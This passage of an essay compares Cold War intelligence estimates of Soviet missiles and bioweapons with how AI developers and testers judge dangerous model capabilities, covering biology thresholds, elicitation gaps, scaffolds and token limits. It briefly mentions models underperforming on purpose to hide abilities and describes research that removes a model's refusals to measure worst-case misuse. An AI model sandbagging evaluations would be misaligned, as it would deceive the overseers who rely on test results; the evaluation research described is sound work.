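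A photograph of a silo does not show how accurate its missile is. Analysts had to infer accuracy from test flights, as they had with the first Soviet ICBM. They expressed it as the distance from the target within which half the warheads would fall. When the Soviet Union began to deploy missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1974, American analysts estimated this distance at about 470 metres at best. They estimated 220 to 280 metres for improved versions that began flight tests in 1977.

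Podvig checked these figures against Soviet records in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). The records gave 650 to 700 metres for the first missiles and 350 to 430 metres for the improved ones. The difference greatly affected how much of the Minuteman force a Soviet attack could be expected to destroy. In 1981 the agencies calculated that a well-executed attack with two warheads per silo would destroy 75 to 80% of the force, rising to about 90% by the mid-1980s. Podvig calculates that even ten years later, the Soviet Union had barely reached the capability the agencies attributed to it in 1981.

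The supposed "window of vulnerability" helped to justify new American missiles, much as the missile gap had. It lasted longer than the missile gap because the mistake was about the accuracy of Soviet missiles, which satellite photographs could not show. The agencies reassessed Soviet accuracy in 1983, and their next estimates moved the expected date of Minuteman's vulnerability to the early 1990s.

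### Team B

The argument about Soviet aims was even harder to settle. In the mid-1970s several members of a board that advised the president on intelligence complained that the official estimates were too complacent. They proposed that an outside group of sceptics study the same data and write its own estimate. The director of the CIA, William Colby, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the group, which became known as Team B.

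Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) attacked the official analysts for relying on "hard data" from satellites and other technical collection. It argued that they interpreted this evidence by asking what an American government would have wanted, a mistake it called mirror-imaging. Because Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, it said, the analysts assumed that Soviet leaders did too and were building missiles only to prevent an attack. Team B gave more weight to Soviet military writing, political doctrine and past conduct. It concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the danger might peak between about 1980 and 1983.

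The complaint about mirror-imaging had some merit. Analysts had underestimated the Soviet missile force of the 1960s partly because they thought a few hundred launchers should be enough for any sensible government. Garthoff, a severe critic of Team B, says the analysts made a similar mistake about the missiles aimed at Europe, which seemed secondary to Washington but not to Moscow.

Garthoff finds, however, that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235. It predicted a mobile anti-missile system, which never appeared. It saw no economic limit on the Soviet build-up, although Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending. When it found no evidence of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines, it treated the lack of evidence as a cause for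 concern. Air Force officers had reasoned similarly about missing launch sites in 1960.

Garthoff had worked on the CIA's estimates and was not a neutral judge, but the figures for bombers and missile defences do not depend on his sympathies. He is more cautious about Soviet aims. He sees no evidence that Soviet leaders ever believed they could win a nuclear war, but says that the intelligence could never have settled the question and that nobody can fully settle it even now. Former Soviet officers have said since the Cold War that their country did not seek the ability to strike first. Podvig's documents support them on one point, showing that around 1970 Soviet leaders chose to put their new missiles in hardened silos, where they could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Historians learned this from papers and people inside the Soviet system.

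### Protecting the measurements

While these disputes continued, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to protect the kind of measurement that had worked. In the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in May 1972, they promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of checking compliance or obstruct them by deliberate concealment. The agreements did not define the phrase, but according to David, both sides understood it to cover satellite photography and the interception of signals. The Soviet government had once shot down an American spy plane, but it now accepted that American satellites would photograph its missile sites.

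The negotiators also chose limits that satellites could check. They froze the number of missile launchers, which analysts could count, but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries then added warheads. By 1979, according to Podvig's figures, almost 500 Soviet missiles carried more than 3,000 warheads in total. The United States had started adding them earlier and still had more overall.

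The evidence could settle an argument when the agreements limited things that could be counted. In 1977 Melvin Laird, a former defense secretary, accused the Soviet Union in *Reader's Digest* of cheating on the 1972 agreements. The secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, answered with a paper that the CIA and the Defense Department had approved. It responded to the complaints in detail and showed that both sides had committed only minor violations and had corrected them.

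The second treaty, SALT II, signed in June 1979, did limit missiles with several independently aimed warheads. A missile with one warhead can look the same in its silo as a missile with six, so the negotiators agreed that if a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them. Checking compliance now depended on what each side could learn from the other's flight tests. During a test, a missile transmits readings on its engines, acceleration and release of warheads to engineers on the ground. American stations had been intercepting these transmissions for years, and the Soviet Union had begun to encrypt some of them.

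SALT II therefore prohibited encrypting test signals when this impeded verification of the treaty. Other encryption remained legal, so the two sides could still argue about which readings the other needed. The United States never ratified the treaty, and the Reagan administration later accused the Soviet Union of breaking this rule. The START treaty of 1991 banned most encryption of test signals and required each country to give the other recordings of its tests, which might include evidence that a satellite or listening post had missed.

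### The Soviet biological weapons programme

No arrangement of this kind covered biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned their development and production but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then greatly expanded its own secret programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other medicines.

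Satellites could photograph the buildings, and American analysts suspected that some of them were used to make biological weapons. But a plant that grows bacteria for a vaccine needs much the same fermenters, ventilation and cold storage as one that grows them for a weapon. Analysts had no equivalent of the paired launch pads at Tyuratam, which had shown them what to look for.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The American government suspected an accident at a military laboratory there. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. The argument lasted more than a decade, even though photographs of the laboratory were available throughout. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had been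 in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

The programme as a whole became known largely through people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a much larger effort than Western governments had suspected. American and British experts visited several sites in 1991 and saw equipment that they thought went well beyond medical needs, but their hosts denied making weapons. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme, and Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, moved to the United States and gave a fuller account. Human sources contributed more than technical collection to what was known about Soviet biological weapons, whereas Garthoff judged that spies had contributed much less than technical collection to American knowledge of Soviet missiles.

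### Is an AI model more like a missile site or a laboratory?

From the outside, a model is more like the laboratory. It is a very large file of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at the file whether the model could help someone grow a virus. Most of the knowledge it would need for that also makes it useful to a vaccine researcher. A satellite photograph of the data centre where a developer trains its models gives only a rough idea of the developer's computing power, much as factory floor space once suggested how many missiles the Soviet Union might build. A developer can also give a model new training or better tools without any outward sign, whereas the launch complex at Yur'ya took more than two years to build, in full view of a camera overhead.

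The comparison with a laboratory is much weaker when a tester can use the model. The experts who visited Biopreparat could look at a fermenter and question the staff, but they could not order the staff to make a batch of anthrax while they watched. An AI tester can do something close to that. If a model breaks into a test computer, the tester sees the ability directly and does not need a defector to report it.

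For a model that outsiders can run, missile accuracy may be a closer comparison than either building. Accuracy could be measured in tests but not seen in a photograph. Soviet engineers, who knew their targets and had complete readings from their own missiles, put the accuracy of the improved versions at 350 to 430 metres. The Americans, watching from a distance with partial data, judged the missiles to be far more accurate than they were. An AI developer has access like that of the Soviet engineers, and an outside tester may have much less. Unlike a missile, however, a model may be able to perform badly on purpose and so hide an ability even from the people who built it.

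## How does a test result become a judgement that a model is dangerous?

The paired launch pads at Yur'ya were firm evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to deploy ICBMs, because it had no other reason to build them. A high score on a virology test is much weaker evidence that an AI model is dangerous, because that judgement also depends on testers' assumptions about how people cause harm and where a model would help them.

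### From a feared harm to a decision

Suppose a developer worries that someone with an ordinary science degree could use its model to make and release a known virus. Testers divide the attack into steps, such as obtaining the virus, growing enough of it and spreading it. For each step, they identify the knowledge and skills the attacker would need, and which of these such a person usually lacks. They then write proxy tasks, which stand in for the real work and require the missing knowledge and skills. The model attempts the tasks, and the testers compare its score with a threshold, often the score of human experts. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer is supposed to act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or stopping further training.

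*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines the assumptions behind this procedure. One is that the testers have thought of every relevant attack. For misuse by people, the testers need to find every route an attacker could find, which is hard if the attacker works for a government with large resources. An AI system acting on its own might use a route no human has considered, and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumption in that case.

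A proxy task can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A low score is reassuring only if nobody could carry out the attack without the ability being tested. A model that cannot work out why a cell culture failed may still be dangerous if an attacker could pay a laboratory to grow the cells. A high score is alarming only if the task includes most of what makes the attack difficult, and a virology quiz leaves out the laboratory work. An ICBM launcher was a good proxy in both respects, because a crew could not fire the missile without one and a finished launcher lacked only a missile and a crew.

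A model's score depends partly on how the testers grade the answers and whether they got the model's best performance. The threshold depends on someone's opinion of how much ability is too much. People who agree that a model has a dangerous ability may still disagree about whether to release it, because the developer may think its safeguards are good enough.

One faulty inference can make the conclusion wrong. The American estimates of 1960 went wrong mainly in the inference from a missile in testing to a missile in wide deployment.

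### Two premises

Barnett and Thiergart find that when a developer argues from test results that a model is safe, the argument usually depends on two premises. The first is that a model which does not show an ability in tests probably cannot use it to cause harm. The second is that weaker abilities, which they call precursor capabilities, will appear before the dangerous ones and give warning of them.

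The first premise requires a complete list of attacks, proxy tasks that an attacker could not bypass, and good elicitation. When testing for misuse, testers only have to elicit more from the model than an attacker could. If an AI system is acting on its own, there is no attacker to compare with, so testers would have to come close to the limit of what the model can do. A model might also narrowly fail each part of a dangerous task in testing, then pick up the missing skill from material it reads during the real task.

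Developers need the second premise because they can test only the models they already have. If today's model lacks even the warning ability, they assume that they can safely train a somewhat stronger one before testing again. Some abilities do seem to come in order. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated software with a hidden back door. In other cases, the dangerous ability might follow the warning ability before the next test, or one improvement in training might produce both at once.

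Soviet launch complexes had to be built in stages, which took many months. Barnett and Thiergart know of no comparable rule for the order in which AI abilities appear. If the danger is misuse, a developer can make up for a missed warning by testing the finished model thoroughly before releasing it. That may be too late if the danger comes from the model itself, since it could cause harm during training or internal use.

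### Anthropic's biology judgements of autumn 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain a known weapon and use it, with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can take the place of one of the world's few leading specialists, whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

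On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, the report that a developer publishes about a new model. In the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It explained that the model's results differed only modestly from those of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and that several weaknesses which had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 had not improved. Most of the reasoning is therefore in the card for Mythos 5.1, where Anthropic describes its tests and the result it would consider notable in each.

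| Task | Threshold it bears on | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan how to acquire a pathogen (two tasks) | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Answer virology questions that include images | CB-1 | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Design DNA that gets past screening | CB-1 | All 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| Predict and design RNA sequences | CB-2 | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people | Above it |
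| Predict which virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Better than a standard protein model | Better |

The DNA task shows how a proxy can go wrong. DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the task tests whether a model can design fragments that pass the screening and still assemble into a virus. Anthropic found that the automatic grading could reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not produce a working virus, and it plans to drop the test.

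The other two CB-1 results were above the notable level. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 "may cross the CB-1 threshold" and said it was difficult to be fully confident either way. It chose to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold, as it had done with earlier models. The safeguards for CB-1 were already in place, including automatic filters on conversations and protection against theft of the model, so Anthropic didn't need to settle the question before deciding what to do.

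CB-2 was harder to judge. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics helped with two tests that used unpublished data, so that a model could not have memorised the answers. In the RNA test, participants receive sequences, each with a number from an undisclosed experiment. They predict the numbers for other sequences and then design new sequences to score as high as possible. Dyno had given this task to 57 people from the leading edge of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts. Its prediction scores were above the 90th percentile of the human participants, and one attempt beat the best human score.

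In Dyno's other test, Mythos 5.1 had to judge which of 1,000 modified shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly. Gene therapists use this virus to carry DNA into cells. Using only its own knowledge and reasoning, the model did better than a simple application of a program trained specifically on proteins.

Anthropic considers these skills necessary but not sufficient for designing a new biological weapon. Researchers also need them to design medicines. The scores are therefore the same kind of evidence as the suspected missile factory at Kuybyshev, which the Soviet Union could have had without building hundreds of missiles.

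The decision on CB-2 depended mainly on what people reported after working with the model. Anthropic asked specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence to develop catastrophic scenarios using a version of Mythos 5.1 with the safety training removed. They rated the model's help from 0, no better than a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, rare insights that a world-leading expert could offer. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in the expert's knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

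The specialists thought the scenarios they had produced with the model were largely feasible. Anthropic gave a similar task to research fellows with general science training, and reviewers rated the fellows' plans only marginally feasible because of serious gaps in the laboratory procedures and practical planning. This is some of the best evidence for Anthropic's conclusion, because if the model could replace a specialist, the fellows should have needed much less specialist knowledge.

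Another exercise suggested the opposite. Five biologists with doctorates each teamed up with an expert in using language models, and each team proposed a way to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell which proposals came from specialists, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, at least in this scenario. The specialists were still better at noticing technical details, including a conflict between several resistance genes that the model had not pointed out.

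Anthropic nevertheless decided that four weaknesses kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The model rarely produced an idea the reviewers considered new, and it tended to arrive at the same design however they prompted it. It went along with weak plans and played down real obstacles until the user objected. It sometimes misreported the findings of scientific papers, and it gave guesses about quantities without labelling them as guesses. A user needs expertise to notice such mistakes, so the model cannot easily replace an expert. This argument is sensible, but Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in the version its experts used than in the finished model, and said this modestly reduced its confidence.

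Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and again judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings from the model's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. In the bacteriophage group, 13 of 16 people said that they could not have finished in that time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earths group. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

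However, no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one overall came from a team of bacteriophage experts. Anthropic found the model very useful for reviewing literature and analysing data, but still poor at judging novelty and which technical details mattered. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use the model as Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards.

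### Do the test reports support the conclusions?

In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart complained that developers drew conclusions about safety from assumptions they had not stated or justified. They proposed that regulators require developers to publish these assumptions, defend them before outside experts, and stop development if the defence failed.

The card for Mythos 5.1 partly answers this complaint. Anthropic explains why it uses each of the newer tests, what result would be notable and which test it no longer trusts. It also names the weaknesses that decided its judgement. A reader can follow the reasoning, but cannot tell what result would have changed the judgement. The notable results for CB-2 do not show this, because Mythos 5.1 achieved them and Anthropic still placed it below the threshold.

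Mowshowitz makes the same objection to the judgement on Mythos 5.2, although he agrees with the judgement itself. He calls such decisions "a function of vibes" and wants to know how high the numbers would have had to be to change it. Each new model is a little better than the last, and he doubts that this method would give advance notice of the one that overcomes the weaknesses. The estimate of working days saved nearly doubled between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Without a stated limit, an outsider can't tell whether that increase brought Mythos 5.2 close to CB-2.

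In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers also accepted that the model was probably below CB-2. They were mainly concerned that the conclusion depended so heavily on the opinions of a few people, possibly fewer than ten. Only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. One gave it a 0 and the other two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, so different experts could easily have given a different assessment. The reviewers also suspected that elicitation was weak in the RNA test, and objected that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of its biology findings.

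Anthropic has moved away from simple pass-or-fail thresholds. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the version of the company's safety policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling a dangerous capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports on all its models, and the card for each new model explains how it changes that assessment. The change is welcome partly because models now score too highly on many of the older tests for a pass to mean much. An overall assessment can also take account of safeguards and of evidence that does not fit on a scale. But outsiders will find it harder to tell when a developer has broken a promise, because they no longer have a simple test result to check it against.

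The CB-2 threshold also changed. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that it used to cover models that could significantly help people develop new weapons, and now covers only those that could replace scarce, world-leading specialists. He considers the new threshold strictly harder to reach and the change a weakening of the policy. He also disputes the assumption that a shortage of such specialists is the only obstacle that matters. Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the system card. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the updated threshold.

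The new wording describes the feared situation more precisely, which should make it easier to design a test. It may also have affected the result. Biologists said Mythos 5.1 saved an expert meaningful time, which many people would call significant help. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have found it harder to explain why the model was below the threshold.

### No natural unit

The number of launchers was a good measure of the Soviet missile force because each launcher counted equally, so any analyst would find the same difference between a force of 4 launchers and a force of 91.

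AI ability has no such unit. A student who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but the scores don't measure how much better. Similarly, Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 on the virology questions is more than twice the experts' average, but this does not make it twice as good a virologist. A small rise in the score might make no practical difference, or it might mean that the model can now supply the one piece of knowledge an attacker was missing.

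Combining many tests does not solve the problem. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that gives each model one number based on its results across many tests, much as an IQ score does for a person. The index uses this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model one unit below the test's difficulty scores about 27%, a model level with it scores 50%, and a model two units above it scores about 88%. Going from 27% to 50% is therefore one unit of progress, and going from 50% to 88% is two.

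These distances depend on the choice of curve. A different S-shaped curve could fit the same test results about as well and space the models differently, while leaving their order much the same. Researchers also keep writing new tests to tell the latest models apart, so an apparent change in the speed of progress may partly reflect a change in the tests.

Minutes are a better-defined unit, but they don't measure ability directly. The testing organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes at a given success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes measured ability directly, the gain between these two models would be larger than all earlier progress in AI. A task's length also depends on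 who does it. METR's own engineers did some tasks from their work about ten times as fast as outsiders did.

The best reply is that a decision may not need a scale. A developer deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know only whether the model is over the threshold. American officials were in a similar position in September 1961. The new estimate of 10 to 25 launchers was well below the number that analysts thought an attack on the main American cities or bomber bases would take, so it hardly mattered that the true number was 4. Anthropic's treatment of CB-1 also supports the reply, because the company could apply its safeguards without determining whether its models had crossed the threshold, let alone by how far.

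The reply works less well when nobody knows where the line should be. In 1961 analysts could state their thresholds in launchers because they could calculate what a given number of warheads would do to an airfield. No one can yet calculate how likely a beginner is to succeed with a model that scores 0.58 on virology questions. The experts' average of 0.221 is a convenient comparison, but an attack might require much more or much less knowledge than that. Trials that measure uplift address this question more directly. Without them, two specialists could accept every score in the system card and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

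Some thresholds also need a scale. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes AI doubling the company's pace of progress, which Anthropic measures partly with its own version of Epoch's index. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate published with Mythos 5.2 was 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a range from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the threshold, but Mowshowitz thought the range was too wide to rule it out. Whether the pace has doubled depends on the distances between models on the index, which depend partly on the curve the researchers chose.

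## Does a failed test show that a model lacks an ability?

In September 1961, American analysts could allow for only a few hidden Soviet launchers because they knew roughly how much of the likely area they had searched. Someone who gets a low score when testing an AI model similarly needs to know how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it. That likelihood is much harder to estimate than the share of an area that has been searched.

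### Lower and upper bounds

A model that breaks into a test computer has shown that it can do so, provided the tester rules out that it found a published solution, made a lucky guess or exploited a fault in the grading. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, for example, counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). When OpenAI's researchers tested the hacking skills of gpt-oss, a model the company planned to release for anyone to download, they blocked websites that held solutions to the test problems (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

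A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, but it may also have refused the task, lacked a tool, misread the instructions or underperformed on purpose. It may have run out of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, which testers limit to control costs. The best score a tester obtains is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers cannot prove an upper bound by experiment, because someone may later get a higher score with a better prompt or tool. They can aim for a more modest limit, such as a level that an attacker with a million dollars would be unlikely to exceed.

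### How much a failure should change an estimate

Suppose that before the test, the tester thinks the model has the ability with probability p. If the model has it, the test will reveal it with probability d. A failure can then come about in two ways. Either the model has the ability and the test misses it, which has probability p(1 − d), or the model lacks the ability, which has probability 1 − p. Together these come to 1 − pd. The probability that the model has the ability despite failing is the first of them divided by the total:

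probability after a failure = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if the test was likely to reveal that ability. A tester might start by thinking there is a 30% chance that the model has the ability. If the test would reveal the ability nine times out of ten, a failure lowers the probability to 0.03/0.73, or about 4%. If the test would reveal it only half the time, a failure lowers the probability to 0.15/0.85, or about 18%.

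The starting point also matters, and people who disagree about AI often start far apart.

| Probability before the test | After failing a test with d = 0.5 | After failing a test with d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | 43% | 13% |

After the weaker test, a sceptic who started at 5% can dismiss the danger, while someone who started at 60% can still reasonably think it nearly as likely as not. The American agencies disagreed in much the same way in June 1961 about what their failed search meant. A stronger test brings the two people closer together, but only if they agree that it is stronger, so a disagreement about a low score can easily become one about the strength of the test, d.

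### Ten missile complexes and ten tests

The figures in this example are invented, not taken from the 1961 search. Suppose a satellite survey covers half of the area where missile complexes are likely, and the country has ten complexes, each placed independently of the others. The survey has an even chance of missing any one complex, so it will miss all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Finding nothing is therefore strong evidence against a force of ten complexes, but weak evidence against a single complex, which the survey would miss half the time.

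Missing a few hidden launchers hardly mattered for the missile gap, since so few would not have given the Soviet Union a lead. Evaluators of an AI model often want to know whether it has one particular ability, which is more like looking for a single launch complex.

Testers can try to make up for this by running more tests. Suppose they run ten, each with an even chance of revealing the ability if the model has it. If the tests were independent, ten failures would lower the probability that the model has the ability from 30% to about 0.04%. But suppose all ten have the same token limit. If it is too low for a serious attempt at any of the tasks, the model will fail all ten for the same reason. If there is an even chance that the limit is high enough, and every test would then reveal the ability, ten failures lower the probability only to 18%, the same as after one failure. Real sets of tests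 lie somewhere between these extremes.

The satellite survey could have had a shared weakness too, for example if Soviet planners had put every complex in areas of persistent cloud, but analysts could at least check a map for such areas. Nobody has a complete list of the ways to get an ability out of a model, so a tester cannot say what share of them a set of tests has covered.

Tests often share a weakness because they use the same scaffold, the program that gives a model tools, keeps track of its earlier work and decides when it stops. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured whether different scaffolds rank the same models similarly on the same tasks. Reliability was 0.85 on one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), CORE-Bench Hard, but only 0.15 on another, OnlineMind2Web, although the second figure is very uncertain. Adding tasks shows more precisely what a model does with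 one scaffold, but not what it would do with another. The paper recommends running the same models in several scaffolds. For a dangerous ability, that would be a better use of money than adding more tasks of the same kind.

### Measured elicitation gaps

The value of d depends largely on the elicitation gap, which is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could do with better elicitation. Davidson and colleagues (2023) described post-training enhancements, which are techniques for getting more out of a finished model without training a new one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites their work as evidence that people can improve a model's performance a surprising amount even without privileged access to it. METR (2024) tested agents built from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on a mixture of moderately easy tasks. It wanted a rough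 estimate of the safety margin testers should add to a score in case the developer improved the model before the next test or somebody stole it and improved it.

The jump on CyberSecEval 2, from 5% of the flaws to all of them, also dates from that period. Models have since become much easier to use, and some simple improvements from those years, such as letting a model reason before it answers, are now standard. So the gaps might have closed.

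#### Tools and prompting

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five recent models on tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace used three scaffolds. One let the model act, look at the result and act again, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third made the model write a plan before it started. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points, after Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software fault. It changed GPT-5.5's scores by only 4 to 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this. However, the simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two, and the models' extended reasoning was switched off, so a careful tester might lose less than 28 points.

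Results on coding tasks are more reassuring. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The later range is narrower even though it mixes two models, but it covers only three scaffolds. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran the same model in different scaffolds and found differences of 0 to 8 points, of which only the largest was clearly more than chance. Token use per solved task varied far more, by a factor of up to 40. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Anthropic's and OpenAI's specialised scaffolds for their own models did no better than METR's general ones.

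*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a larger difference, from a leaderboard on which a single model's score varied by nearly 48 points between scaffolds. Differences this large probably reflect the weakness of the worst scaffold more than the limits of the best. On ordinary coding tasks, a skilled tester with a well-developed scaffold seems to miss little of a model's ability. That is less reassuring for a task that still lacks a good scaffold, and two good scaffolds that give similar results may still share a limitation.

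#### Computing time

For many hard tasks, a low token limit is now a more serious problem than a poor scaffold. McFadyen, Jorgensen and their colleagues, most of them at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, ran six models on five benchmarks with far more tokens than usual. Anthropic and OpenAI had released the models between May 2025 and March 2026. When a model filled its working memory, the scaffold replaced its earlier work with a summary so it could continue. The model could also submit any number of answers, and in half the runs it received feedback on whether each one was right.

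| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks in a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
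| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The two software benchmarks show little gain partly because testers already allow millions of tokens on them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a rise of about 25% on these benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens, so a tester with a low limit would have missed much of that gain. Extra tokens made almost no difference on the medical benchmark, even though its usual limit is small.

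Low token limits have hidden the most ability in computer security. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A human expert would need about 20 hours to attack AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, from start to finish, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated the time horizon of the best models of spring 2026 on security tasks, at an 80% success rate. It was roughly 2 hours of human work with 2.5 million tokens and roughly 14 hours with 50 million.

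A sevenfold difference could determine whether a developer thinks its model has reached a capability threshold. Finding out would cost an attacker little, since an attempt with the 50-million limit in AISI's tests cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models generally make better use of a large token limit, solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. A fixed limit can therefore understate a new model's ability more than an older one's. On AISI's security tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even those results gave only a lower bound on ability.

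#### Repeated attempts and further training

An attacker who fails may be able to try again, but how much this helps depends on whether they can recognise a success. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised the score by 25 points when the model learned whether each was right, but by only 9 when it did not. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, point out that hackers usually have this feedback, because they can see whether they have got in. On a copy of a program, they can also reset it and retry as often as they like, though on a live system several failed logins may lock the account. Someone trying to grow a virus gets slower and less certain feedback, so a gap measured in computer security may not carry over to biology.

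Wei and colleagues limited themselves to eight hours on one powerful processor to improve a small, freely available model. They tried several methods, including repeated attempts, rewriting the prompt after a failure and training the model on its own successful solutions. Its score on a set of security problems written for high-school students rose by more than 40% relative to its starting score. The test was easy and had 36 problems, but the researchers used no stronger model and no outside knowledge.

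OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss was much larger. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing time. They first trained the model to refuse almost no unsafe prompts, then trained it on biology problems and on using a web browser. On one test about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and adding the browser. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had made training data for that task.

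The same effort achieved little in computer security. Training on 264 hacking problems produced a slight improvement that could have been chance. Other methods, such as copying the successful work of a stronger model, added no more than four points. In the simulated networks, the model scored 0% without hints both before and after training. It had never refused these tasks, and it failed mostly because of general faults such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon.

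### How far can testers close the gap?

Unlike a photo interpreter, an AI tester can repeat a failed search at will, using a copy of the model with its refusals removed. By adding tokens or training in stages, the tester can see whether more effort still raises the score. If the score is still rising at the limit, the test was too short, but if it has levelled off, the tester has some reason to think that d, the chance of detecting an ability the model has, is high.

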